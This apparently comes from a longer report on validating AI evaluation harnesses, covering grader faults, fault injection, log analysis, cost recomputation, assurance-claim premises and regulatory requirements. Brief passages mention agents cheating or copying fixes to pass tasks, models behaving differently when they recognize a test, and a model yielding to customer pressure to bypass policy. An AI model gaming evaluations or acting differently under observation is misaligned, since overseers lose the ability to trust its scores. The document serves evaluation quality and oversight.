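### Reference solutions and untouched code

For coding tasks, the two basic controls are that the reference solution must pass the tests and the unmodified code must fail them. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) required both before comparing scaffolds on private coding tasks, along with consistent verdicts when the same work was graded repeatedly. These checks exposed one faulty reference solution before any scored run.

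The first full round of grading nevertheless produced 85 grader errors, which Arjmandi traced to a full disk. Checks before a run can't catch a problem that develops during it, so it makes sense to repeat a few controls at the end. The problem was easy to fix because the grader had reported the errors as errors, not as failed tests. Arjmandi deleted the results for 114 suspect runs and graded them again, which left 792 verdicts and no errors. If the grader had recorded every error as a failure, about a tenth of those verdicts would have been unfounded.

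Both controls can give the expected results even when the tests reject correct solutions. Roughly 30 of Arjmandi's tasks have tests that refer to internal parts of the program by their exact names. The reference solution uses those names, so it passes, and the untouched code fails as it should, but a correct solution that uses other names also fails. A third control, a correct solution written by someone who hasn't seen the reference, could expose this.

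In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the reference-solution control on a large scale. They converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format, Harbor, so that any supported agent can attempt any of them. They instruct contributors to verify that every reference solution passes. In some benchmarks, not all of them did, often because the original benchmark had faults.

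| Benchmark | Reference solutions that pass | Main reason for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99.2% | Data or infrastructure errors |
| SWT-Bench | 97.7% | A parsing problem in the original benchmark |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 97% | 15 invalid solutions and nine timeouts |
| GSO | 87.3% | Variable speed measurements |

GSO tests whether agents can make programs faster, but 13 of its 102 reference solutions don't reliably run faster than the starting code. A model's failure on one of those 13 tasks is weak evidence about its ability. Other benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench, have no reference solutions to run as a control.

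Shi and colleagues also compare each converted benchmark with the original. They run the same agent and model on both, usually three times each, and accept the conversion if the average scores agree within a margin based on their standard errors. This catches many conversion mistakes but misses any fault that both versions share, and three runs are too few to reveal small differences. People who later reviewed the hardest tasks found a conversion fault in all four GAIA2 benchmark tasks they examined. The converted version never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did.

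### Breaking the grader on purpose

Passing a control is reassuring only if a faulty harness would have failed it. Fault injection tests this by deliberately adding a fault to the code and checking whether the controls detect it. Software engineers call the systematic version mutation testing and each altered copy of the program a mutant.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, applied the method to TAU-bench's grader. The grader replays the reference solution and never restores the agent's version of the database, a side effect others had already reported. The first grading is unaffected because the grader saves a fingerprint of the agent's version before the replay. However, Chen's harness graded each episode separately after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution's result, so the grader compared the reference solution with itself.

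The harness reported a 94.3% success rate across 4,320 retail episodes, but the rate fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell by 34 points and Qwen3.7-Plus's by 25, so DeepSeek dropped from first place to third of four. The simplest control, an agent that says goodbye without changing anything, exposes this fault. When Chen ran one, the faulty setup recorded its database as correct.

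Chen's test suite has eight checks. Three are known-answer controls: an agent that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling must pass. The other five look for side effects:

- Grading must not change the environment.
- Grading twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The order in which the harness grades episodes must not matter.
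- If the grader hits an error, it must restore the environment and report the error.
- When a session ends, the environment must still hold what the agent left there.

Chen wrote 21 faulty versions of the grader and tried each on retail tasks, airline tasks and an artificial set. In 57 of the 63 combinations of grader and task set, a separate test confirmed that the faulty grader behaved differently from the sound one. The suite detected 54 of these and did not flag the repaired grader.

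The three misses all involved the same mutant, which hid its own errors. The check for error handling deliberately provokes an error and records the result. Because the mutant hid that error, the check recorded "not applicable". Evaluators should therefore treat "not applicable" as unresolved. In a separate experiment, no check detected that the grader accepted a required number inside a longer one, because the suite contained no near-miss answers.

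Grading the same episode twice and comparing only the two verdicts did worst, catching none of the 57 faults. This check becomes useful when it also compares the state each grading leaves behind.

Chen wrote both the faults and the checks, so the 54 out of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown faults. The method also did not work on AppWorld, another agent benchmark. AppWorld builds the correct final state only inside its own run, and Chen's program could not reconstruct that state from the recorded calls, so there was no known right answer to test the grader against.

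### Harnesses that pass their own tests

A perfect result on a harness's own test suite can mean very little. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes a harness for measuring what AI agents add when banks check their credit models. Three successive versions of the harness passed all their own tests while containing defects.

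| Version | Own tests passed | Defects found later | One of the defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 of 15 | 3 | Two programs meant to check each other shared the same code |
| 0.4 | 41 of 41 | 5 | The comparison never ran the program under test, so every comparison passed |
| 0.6 | 62 of 62 | 1 | Missing or invalid outputs dropped out of the error rates |

Ahmadi Achachlouei found the nine defects in AI-assisted reviews and then reconstructed them as 16 mutants. Three mutants passed the test suite until checks were added specifically for them. The current suite rejects all 16, which is good evidence that the old defects haven't returned but very weak evidence that the suite would find a new one. One of the original defects was wording that hinted at the answer. When Ahmadi Achachlouei planted three newly worded hints, one at a time, each passed all 64 checks because the checks look for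 particular words.

The same project shows how controls can test a metric as well as the code that computes it. Ahmadi Achachlouei scored five scripted agents with known behavior. One was ideal, and each of the others had a different flaw, such as repeating problems that the bank's ordinary tests had already reported. All four flawed agents got the same plain accuracy score, 4 out of 6. Under the project's own metrics, all five agents got different results, and only the ideal one received credit for finding anything new.

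Repairs can introduce faults too. One by Li and colleagues produced the ToxiGen scorer described earlier, whose search of only the 50 most likely tokens drove the measured effects of layout and wording to exactly zero. The statistic they used made the result look even better:

ratio = effect of changing the meaning / max(effect of changing the layout, effect of changing the wording, 0.01)

A high ratio suggests that the benchmark responds to a question's meaning rather than its appearance. Suppose the true effects are 0.10 for meaning, 0.08 for layout and 0.05 for wording, so the ratio is 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25. If the fault sets the layout and wording effects to zero but leaves the meaning effect unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, and the benchmark appears excellent.

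Li and colleagues propose testing the repaired code and inspecting individual outputs after each repair. Rerunning the full control set is also worthwhile, because the repair may have introduced a fault elsewhere. An effect of exactly zero across 200 questions is suspicious, since even a trivial change usually alters a few answers.

### From 1% of the items to all of them

Stubs can't show how a real model and its hosting service will behave. Once the controls pass, the evaluator can run the real model on 1% of the items, then 10%, then all of them, checking the records at each stage. The first 1% should be a random sample, because the items at the top of a file may all be one type. The evaluator should run every model in the comparison on this sample, since some faults, like the newline problem on RedSage-Bench, affect only one model.

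On a benchmark of 5,000 items, the first stage has 50 items and the second has 500. A fault that affects every item will appear in the first stage. A fault that affects 1% of items has about a 40% chance of occurring at least once among 50 items (1 − 0.99^50) and more than a 99% chance among 500. It can occur without anyone noticing, so the evaluator needs to look at the records as well as the scores.

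It helps to decide in advance what will stop the run. For example, the evaluator might stop it if more than 1% of requests fail, if the extractor reads fewer than 95% of replies, or if the score on any control changes. After a repair, the run should start again from the 1% stage. Otherwise the final score will mix results from before and after the repair.

Stopping early can save a lot of money. Shi and colleagues used more than $300,000 of compute to run eight models on 54 benchmarks. If the cost were spread evenly, stopping a run of that size after 1% would waste about $3,000.

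A staged run is also a good time to confirm which model is replying. Before each phase, Arjmandi's software compares the model name that the service reports with the intended one. The software at one point checked a provider's default route while the study used a different one, so Arjmandi changed it to check the route the study used. Asking the model about itself is less reliable. DeepSeek's model, for example, gave three different dates for the end of its training data.

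### Reading what the model received and wrote

Evaluators should read the prompt exactly as the harness sent it, because the code that sends it may differ from the code they checked. Li and colleagues set out to test whether changing the labels on answer options affects scores. They stored the new label style in a field of each question. One prompt-building program used this field, but the repaired scorer had its own prompt builder, which ignored it. When they compared prompts from the first program, the change was missing from only 0.2% of TruthfulQA cases and 1.8% of BBQ cases, but it was missing from every prompt the scorer used.

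Reading a small random sample of prompts and replies will reveal common faults. A sample of thirty records has a 96% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 10% of items, but only 26% if the fault affects 1%. Evaluators can improve their chances by also reading unusual records, such as the shortest replies, unexpected passes and items that every model failed.

For agents, this means reading long logs of messages, actions and tool outputs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that no agent benchmark is credible without it. They reason that someone who deploys an agent because of a high score assumes that the score reflects its ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent acts safely. A pass or fail can't confirm any of these. An agent might pass by copying a fix from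 the project's history, fail because its scaffold lacked a tool, or complete a task after taking a dangerous step.

An evaluator should start with a specific question and check that the logs contain everything needed to answer it, including the full instructions and the grader's decision. The evaluator then writes a rubric for labeling the logs. If a model applies the rubric, people should check its labels, ideally on logs that weren't used to write the rubric. Finally, the evaluator compares how often the labeled behavior occurs in passing and failing attempts. For example, cheating that occurs almost entirely in failed attempts hasn't inflated the score much.

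Kirgis and colleagues tried this on TAU-bench Airline with 13 models. A model judge flagged cases where the grading seemed wrong, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine conflicts with the airline's policy, eight ambiguous instructions and eight database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

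The near doubling is weaker evidence that the excluded tasks were faulty than it looks, because removing any 25 tasks that nearly every model fails would raise the average about as much. The researchers had begun by looking for tasks with very low success rates, and the two averages imply that models solved only about 1.6% of the excluded tasks five times out of five. The researchers' manual check is better evidence, as is the fact that another team had independently reported many of the same problems.

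The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in on tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules, even though the two models had similar scores.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even better benchmarks would not make log analysis unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also reject the view that only results matter, because a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a lucky or dangerous success is a poor basis for that prediction.

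The third objection is that log analysis is expensive and relies on model judges, which can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a behavior in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more informative than paying for additional runs. This is plausible, but a judge that reads logs is another grader and needs its own controls. Their claim that log analysis is the "only mechanism" for verifying that evaluations measure what they are supposed to measure also seems too strong for faults in the harness. A control using one do-nothing agent would have caught Chen's inflated scores without any log reading. Log analysis is most valuable for finding problems that nobody knew to write a control for.

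Institutes already routinely read logs as a check. The UK's AI Security Institute analyzed almost 6,400 logs from its testing exercises to supplement its pass rates. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) works through a run of Cybench's hacking challenges to find out whether the evaluation had worked as intended. This check requires accurate logs, and logs aren't always accurate. HAL's airline records, for example, contain the grader's actions.

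### Recomputing results from raw records

A final check is to recalculate the reported figures from the lowest-level records available, preferably with new code. Liu did this for the costs on HAL, whose harness records a model call both in a wrapper function and in the provider's software inside it, with the same response and token count. HAL added up every record, so it counted those calls twice.

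The reported usage was exactly twice the correct amount in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 appeared on the leaderboard at $149.98, although its true cost was $74.99. Either price would be believable for 50 airline tasks. The error depended on the scaffold and the provider, so it could have changed how the models ranked by cost. On one scientific coding benchmark, the reported costs were correct for all ten runs with one scaffold but about twice the true cost for most runs with the other two.

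Liu found the fault by adding up only the outermost record of each call and comparing the total with HAL's. Liu recommends that harnesses print the ratio of the two totals for every run, since a ratio of exactly 2 is an obvious sign of double counting. A code review might well have missed the fault, because adding up every record looks like a careful way to avoid omissions.

Arjmandi made a different mistake with costs. Providers charge less for cached tokens, which are text they have recently processed and stored. Some software includes these tokens in its input token count, and some lists them separately. Arjmandi's program assumed one convention for every scaffold, so it counted cached tokens twice for some. For one scaffold, the recorded costs were roughly five to eight times too high. The first version of the paper based its cost conclusions on these figures, and Arjmandi corrected them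 in September 2026 after going back to the raw usage records.

Recomputing results can't recover data missing from the records. Arjmandi now estimates that the general-purpose scaffold cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the vendor's scaffold when both used Claude Opus 4.8. But 58 runs on the Anthropic account ended without a usage record. Depending on which scaffold those runs belonged to, the ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, so either scaffold could have been cheaper.

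Raw records can also let evaluators correct the scores from a flawed run. Chen could not have repeated the 4,320 episodes exactly, since the provider offered no way to control the randomness or keep the same model version. Instead, Chen replayed the saved actions, which corrected the scores without calling a model. To check the replay, Chen compared all 33,402 tool outputs with the originals and found no differences.

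### When to test again

A test result applies to the configuration tested. The table lists suggested tests to repeat after a change, and each row includes a case discussed earlier.

| Change | Tests to repeat | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Staged run; reading replies | Qwen3.6 wrote a newline before its answer and returned nothing |
| New provider or hosting service | Injected failures; model name; staged run | Gemini's answers were unreadable five times as often through one service |
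| New scaffold | Do-nothing agent and reference solution; graded fraction | HAL's Generalist ended episodes in a way that skipped grading |
| New token limit or prompt | Cut-off replies; staged run | Azure rejected every request that set a five-token limit |
| New grader version or task data | All controls; re-grading of saved outputs | New tau2-bench code misread old telecom files |
| Any repair | Everything | Li and colleagues' repaired scorer defaulted to one label |

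Some changes happen without the evaluator's knowledge, as when a provider updates a model but keeps its name. A short control set and a few saved items are therefore worth running at the start of every evaluation. Chen suggests adding grader checks to continuous integration, the automatic testing that runs whenever developers change their code.

Zhao and colleagues found that only five of the 57 harnesses they studied (8.8%) alert users when scores fall between runs. Such an alert would catch a new fault that lowers scores, but would miss one that raises them or was there from the start.

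### What testing costs and what a wrong score costs

Testing is worth its price if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Let T be the cost of testing, p the chance of a serious fault, d the chance that the tests find it, and L the loss if nobody does. Ignoring false alarms, testing pays when

T < p × d × L

The earlier example assumed a 20% chance (p) of serious misgrading and a control that a faulty harness fails 90% of the time. If a wrong score would only mean repeating a $10,000 run, testing is worth up to 0.20 × 0.90 × $10,000 = $1,800. If it would lead a company to choose the wrong product and lose $500,000, testing is worth up to $90,000. These figures are made up, and p is hard to estimate for a real harness. But even the best-tested harnesses in this literature have had serious faults, so an estimate near zero would need a good reason.

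The first few tests stay far below either limit. Chen's eight checks, including all the runs on faulty graders, took about 11 minutes of computing on the retail tasks and 25 minutes on the airline tasks, with no model calls, and caught 54 of the 57 faults. A basic version took about 6 and 14 minutes and caught 34. For most evaluators, catching 20 more faults would be worth the extra 16 minutes or so.

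Testing a harness mostly takes people's time, because someone has to write the controls, work out the expected scores and read the logs. Much of that work can be reused, so a harness that runs every week needs less of it per evaluation. For a one-off comparison of two models on a small test, scoring all the replies by hand may take less time.

Finding faults after publication can also take an auditor little work. Liu found four errors on two leaderboards in a few days, without running an agent or calling a model. But by then, other people may already have chosen a scaffold or cited a cost based on the incorrect numbers.

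## What an assurance claim requires of the evaluation software

An assurance claim is a statement about a model's safety or ability that other people are meant to rely on, backed by stated evidence. "This model cannot break into a company network" is one example. If the evidence is a benchmark score, the claim depends on several assumptions about how the harness produced that score.

### The premises between a score and a claim

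The argument can be set out as follows.

1. The harness put the items to the model as the benchmark specifies.
2. The text stored as each answer is the model's own and is complete.
3. The harness read each answer correctly.
4. The evaluator treated missing items in the way stated beside the score.
5. The verdicts are accurate to within a known error.
6. The model, harness, grader and task data are the versions named.
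7. The test measures the property that the claim is about.
8. So the score supports the claim, within the stated error.

The first six premises are about whether the number is accurate, and the seventh is about whether it is relevant. For each premise, the table lists the evidence that would support it and the objection that seems hardest to answer.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
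| 1. Items as specified | Saved prompts, compared with the specification | The specified prompt may suit this model badly |
| 2. The model's own text | Status codes, stop reasons and a record of who wrote each entry | The text may come from a degraded copy of the model |
| 3. Correct reading | Extracted answers compared with replies by hand | A mixed sample can miss one model with an unusual style |
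| 4. Missing items | Counts of attempted and graded items, with worst-case bounds | Failures may cluster on the most dangerous items |
| 5. Known error | Sensitivity and specificity, measured for each group compared | The people who label the reference sample also make mistakes |
| 6. Named versions | Version numbers for the code, data and judge, plus the provider's name | Providers can change a model without renaming it |
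| 7. The right property | A definition of the property and reasons why these tasks measure it | A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test |

The first objection can defeat a claim even if the harness works perfectly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that results from a prompt that doesn't work well on a model are weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model can't do something must therefore first try to get the model's best performance, which engineers call capability elicitation. The network recommends tuning prompts and settings on one set of items and reporting the score on another, and suggests holding back 20% to 30% of the items as a starting point.

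A score based only on the held-back items is less precise than one based on the whole test. On a 1,000-item test where the model gets about half right, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the whole test and 3.2 points for 250 held-back items. The network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that a very large benchmark doesn't need to hold back as large a share.

The objections to premises 2 and 6 are hard to answer from outside the hosting service, because it may be running a compressed version of the model or a faulty configuration. The network suggests checking a small exploratory set, of perhaps two to five items, for rough agreement with published scores. That is far too few items for this purpose, because a model whose accuracy had dropped from 80% to 60% would still answer at least four out of five questions correctly about a third of the time.

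For premise 7, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon and justify the link between the phenomenon and the measurement. Tests of behavior face an extra difficulty, because a model that declines a request when it recognizes a test may comply when a customer makes the same request. Evaluators can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the network cautions that the model may have recognized the test even if they find none.

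### Seven premises at 95%

If a premise is false, the score no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true. Gilda and Gilda argue that a conclusion can be no more reliable than its least-supported premise, and they recommend taking the minimum by default when combining evidence in safety-critical evaluations.

When premises must all be true, even the lowest of their individual probabilities is too high an estimate of the chance that they all are. Suppose each of the seven premises has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all seven are true is then at most 95%. It is 0.95^7, or about 70%, if they are independent, and could be as low as 1 − 7 × 0.05 = 65% if no two ever fail together. In practice they probably tend to fail together, since an evaluator who never reads the replies is likely to miss several kinds of fault, so the true figure may be somewhat above 70%.

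A similar choice arises when a claim rests on several scores. Gilda and Gilda give the example of a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. The average is 0.79, which hides the low score for factual accuracy. They also ranked 54 models on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with ten tests, once by average score and once by lowest score. No model was in the top five of both rankings.

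That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the lowest scores tended to come from a translation test whose metric gives even strong models only around 0.26. Ranking models by their lowest score was therefore close to ranking them by translation. Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the scores are on comparable scales. But Gilda and Gilda's main recommendation, that evaluators should disclose how they combine scores, doesn't depend on this example.

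### The dangerous error depends on the claim

Premise 5 requires a known error, but an error that is harmless for one claim can be fatal to another.

| Claim | Dangerous error | Records to read first |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot do this" | Correct work marked wrong | Recorded failures |
| "The model declines to do this" | Failed attempts counted as refusals | Recorded refusals |
| "The model does this reliably" | Wrong work marked correct | Recorded passes |
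| "Model B is safer than model A" | A grader that errs more on one of them | Items where the two verdicts differ |

For the first claim, suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of 400 hacking tasks. Its new model solves 240, or 60%. But 80 of its solutions save their result under a file name that the tests don't expect, so the harness marks them wrong and reports 40%. The company announces that the model is below the limit and releases it without the safeguards.

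An evaluator who doubts the announcement can work out how much misgrading it would take to overturn it. The reported score is 40 tasks short of the limit, and the harness recorded 240 failures. The announcement is therefore wrong if at least 40 of those 240, or 16.7%, were really successes (and the recorded successes are sound). If the share were that high, a random sample of 17 recorded failures would include at least one with a probability of about 95%:

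1 − (1 − 0.167)^17 ≈ 0.95

In this example a third of the recorded failures are wrong, so the sample would almost certainly expose the problem. The claim needs more checking when the score is closer to the limit. If the harness had reported 48%, only eight of 208 recorded failures would need to be wrong to invalidate the claim, and the evaluator would have to read about 77 of them for the same confidence.

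For the second claim, suppose an evaluator gives an agent 200 harmful tasks to find out how often it refuses. The agent refuses 120 and attempts the other 80. In 50 of those attempts, the terminal in the test environment fails to open, so the agent gives up. The grader checks only whether harm resulted. It finds harm in 30 cases, and the harness records the other 170 as refusals.

The evaluator reports that the agent declines 85% of harmful tasks, when it declined 60%. Repairing the terminal would not make the agent more willing, but it could raise the rate of completed harmful tasks from 15% to as much as 40%. A claim that a model declines needs positive evidence that it declined, so the harness should record refusals, attempts and unresolved cases separately. Reading the recorded refusals would also have exposed this fault, since 50 of the 170 (29%) were in fact attempts.

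### A gate that withholds the verdict

*Auditing the Audit*, by Li and colleagues, proposes that auditors should sometimes refuse to give a verdict at all. It deals with audits like the researchers' own, described earlier, which edit a benchmark's questions to see whether the score responds to meaning rather than appearance. Li and colleagues sort what went wrong in theirs into five classes:

- **Edits that never reach the scorer**, as when it ignored the new labels on answer options.
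- **Misread answers**, where the results depend on what a pattern can match.
- **Scoring that departs from the benchmark's intended method**, including the ToxiGen fault.
- **Broken pairing**, where the program estimates uncertainty by resampling the original and edited questions separately, although they belong together.
- **A metric that doesn't suit the benchmark**, as with BBQ, where a fair model should give the same answer after the question switches from one social group to another.

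The third class includes an error that reversed the meaning of a score. CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences, one of which is more stereotypical. The program treated the first sentence in each pair, which was the stereotypical one, as the correct answer. Mistral-7B's score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness, but the model had nearly always preferred the stereotype.

Li and colleagues then set six conditions that an audit must meet before its result counts as "confirmatory":

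1. Fewer than 20% of edits leave the scorer's prompt unchanged, and any pattern-based extractor reads at least 95% of replies.
2. The score on unedited questions beats a trivial baseline, such as guessing, by at least two standard errors.
3. The larger of the layout and wording effects is at least 0.02, so that the ratio described earlier doesn't have a denominator near zero.
4. The uncertainty estimate keeps each question together with its edited versions.
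5. The auditor states whether a change of meaning ought to change the answer on this benchmark.
6. Every repair to the scoring comes with an inspection of individual outputs and a test that fails on the old bug.

They applied the gate to two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on five safety benchmarks, using 200 questions from each benchmark. For each of the ten model-benchmark pairs, which they call cells, a fixed procedure checked the possible statuses in order and assigned the first that applied.

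| Cells | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, both models | Ineligible | The edits changed the question, but the scorer read only the answer choices |
| BBQ, Mistral | Ineligible | The metric penalizes the response a fair model should give |
| BBQ, Qwen | Failed a numerical check | It scored 34.0%, and guessing would score 33.3% |
| XSTest, Mistral | Failed two numerical checks | Its score was too close to the baseline, and its layout and wording effects were too small |
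| XSTest, Qwen; ToxiGen, both models | Scorer unvalidated | Nobody had compared the scorer with human labels |
| TruthfulQA, both models | Exploratory | They passed every check in force, but two checks were not yet in force |

The second condition shows how the numerical checks work. With 200 three-option questions, the standard error of guessing is √(1/3 × 2/3 / 200), or 3.3 points, so Qwen had to score about 40% on BBQ to pass. BBQ's unsuitable metric would also have made this cell ineligible, but the procedure reports a failed numerical check first because that reason is more specific.

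The TruthfulQA results looked strong, since the ratio of the effect of meaning to the effect of surface changes was 13.0 for Qwen and 8.3 for Mistral, with both confidence intervals far above 1. Li and colleagues still withheld confirmatory status, which requires all six conditions. They had only proposed the fifth and sixth and had not built them into the procedure, so no cell could have qualified, whatever the data showed.

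Auditors who withhold a verdict can still report the data. The next step depends on the status. An ineligible cell needs a different audit, an unvalidated scorer needs human labels, and an exploratory result can be published if it is labeled exploratory. Li and colleagues also want auditors to publish a log of every fault they found, including how they found it, what a reader would have seen in the numbers, whether a repair introduced it, and how much the fix changed the result.

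An evaluator could treat an ordinary score the same way. If the harness stores service errors as answers, the evaluator would publish "no result" and give that reason, even if the score looked plausible.

The study's stated limits are that it covered two small models with one prompt template, that its list of failure classes is incomplete, and that two of the faults were discovered after the analysis plan was registered. The thresholds are engineering choices. For example, the 0.02 threshold in the third condition is well below two standard errors for a sample of this size (about 0.07), although varying it between 0.01 and 0.05 left every cell's status unchanged. Even a favorable confirmatory result would show only that changes of meaning had larger effects than changes of appearance, and those effects could be in the wrong direction.

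The case study also can't show that the gate would accept a sound audit, because nothing could pass. Its rejection of faulty audits therefore doesn't show that it can tell them from sound ones. To test that, someone would need to implement the last two conditions and run the gate on an audit already known to be good, just as evaluators check a harness with reference answers.

### What the public rules require

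Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. It requires them to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to test the tools.

A code of practice requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Providers can follow the code or show compliance in another way, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

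The code's internal validity requirement comes closest to requiring accurate software. Results must be as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and "free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine the results". A harness that graded error messages would not meet this standard. But the code's examples of how to demonstrate internal validity include large samples, repeated runs and detailed inspection of outputs, and none of them is a test of the harness with answers whose score is already known. A provider could do everything on that list and still miss a grading fault. Reproducibility doesn't rule out such a fault either, since a repeatable score can still be wrong. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers non-binding suggestions for practices that may promote the same three qualities.

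Under another provision of the code, a provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model, which lightens some of the provider's duties. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks. A harness that lowered only the new model's scores because it misparsed the replies would help that model qualify. The code calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, but providers can't choose a sensible margin unless they have measured the error.

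In the United States, the main federal guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results, and is intended mainly for technical staff at organizations that test AI. NIST has since opened other drafts for comment, including AI 200-2 in August and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", and uplift is the extra help that AI gives people with a task.

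The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its July 2026 guidance on AI 800-2, and the guidance comes closer to calling for a validated harness. It recommends that evaluators check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, begin with small runs, and keep full logs for both the judge and the model, along with the exact version of the code. These recommendations mainly cover tests of ability. They leave out refusal testing and other tests of how a model tends to behave, so they offer less help to an evaluator who wants to claim that a model declines harmful requests.

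State laws have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside assessors. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who doesn't examine the harness could confirm that a developer ran every test promised in its framework without learning whether the answers were graded correctly.

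So none of Article 55, the EU's code and California's law explicitly requires anyone to validate evaluation software, and NIST's guidance isn't binding. Li and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about the AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and a Chinese national standard. In their reading, all three call for documented evidence from evaluations, but none mandates a particular academic benchmark.

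Giving outsiders access doesn't ensure accurate scores either, because an outside evaluator who uses the company's faulty harness will get the same wrong score. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluations useful now that key AI companies have promised access to their operations. Published records would help more than access, because other people can re-grade them. NIST encourages evaluators to share transcripts or information about their configurations and review processes.

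### Laboratories and aircraft

Other fields do require people to validate measuring software before they use it. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, a laboratory must validate the system it uses to collect, process and report data before introducing it. It must also validate any change to that system, including a configuration change, before putting it into effect. The laboratory may treat commercial software in general use as sufficiently validated within the range it was designed for.

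Aviation ties the requirement to how people use a tool. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for software on aircraft, developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, sets five qualification levels. The strictest applies to tools whose output becomes part of the most critical flight software. Tools that only look for errors fall into the two least strict levels, because they can miss a fault but can't add one to the aircraft. Even at the lowest level, someone has to write down what the tool must do and test whether it does.

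An evaluation harness is most like an error-finding tool, since it doesn't alter the model. Aviation's test for whether a tool needs qualification, which depends on whether anyone checks its output, also works well for harnesses. A wrong automatic verdict does little damage when people read and grade every reply themselves, but when nobody reads the replies, the assurance claim depends entirely on the software.

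The comparison fails in several ways. A laboratory that measures lead in water can buy a sample with a certified lead concentration and run it through the whole procedure. Evaluators can prepare replies with known scores, but nobody can supply a model with a certified level of hacking ability, so premise 7 has no equivalent of the certified sample.

The allowance for widely used software is also much less safe in AI evaluation. Lead produces the same signal in a new water sample as in the last one, but a new model may write its answers in a way the harness has never handled, as Qwen3.6 did on RedSage-Bench. Years of use with other models therefore don't show that the software is working within its range. An aircraft maker can also keep the same version of a tool throughout a project, but an evaluator testing a hosted model can't keep the service from changing.

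Accreditation bodies inspect laboratories, and aviation authorities decide whether to accept a tool's qualification, but none of the AI rules described above sets up an equivalent check on harnesses.

### How much validation is enough

One position is that nobody should publish an assurance claim until the harness has passed a full set of tests. Its supporters can point out that readers of a score cannot see a silent fault, and that those who save money by skipping the tests are usually not the ones harmed by a wrong safety claim. A fixed requirement is also harder to get around, whereas evaluators who decide for themselves how much checking is enough may check least when the first result is the one they hoped for. Li and colleagues' gate is an example of this approach, because a missing check is enough to withhold the confirmatory status however good the numbers look.

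The other position is that the effort spent on validation should depend on the decision at stake. NIST notes that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. A heavy validation requirement could leave these organizations with no tests at all, or leave testing to a few large companies. Full validation can also go out of date, since a new model or provider can break a harness that passed last month. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should put first, and whether less resource-intensive versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

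Gilda and Gilda suggest adjusting the level of caution by labeling every score with the strength of its evidence, the conditions it applies to and a date after which someone should repeat the test. They assign each type of evidence a maximum reliability, from 0.70 for a model judge to 0.95 for a controlled human study and 1.00 for a mathematical proof. The maximum for model judges is based partly on a finding that models describe their own reasoning faithfully only 25% to 39% of the time, but that finding doesn't measure how well they grade someone else's answer. The studies described earlier also show that judges vary far too much for a single maximum, so a measured error rate would be more useful.

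Scaling the amount of checking seems right, provided that every assurance claim is backed at least by the controls with known scores. These take minutes of computing, so a shortage of resources is a poor reason to publish without them. Further checking can depend on how much harm a wrong claim would do and how close the score is to the limit, as in the hacking example, where the evaluator needed to read 17 recorded failures in one case and 77 in the other.

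The weakness of scaling checks to a score's intended use is that people may later use the score for something else. A developer might check a harness lightly because the score is only for an internal comparison, and a colleague might later cite that score as evidence that the model is safe to release. Gilda and Gilda's labels for conditions and expiry would help, especially if evaluators also listed the checks they had run. A reader could then see that nobody had tested the harness for the new purpose.
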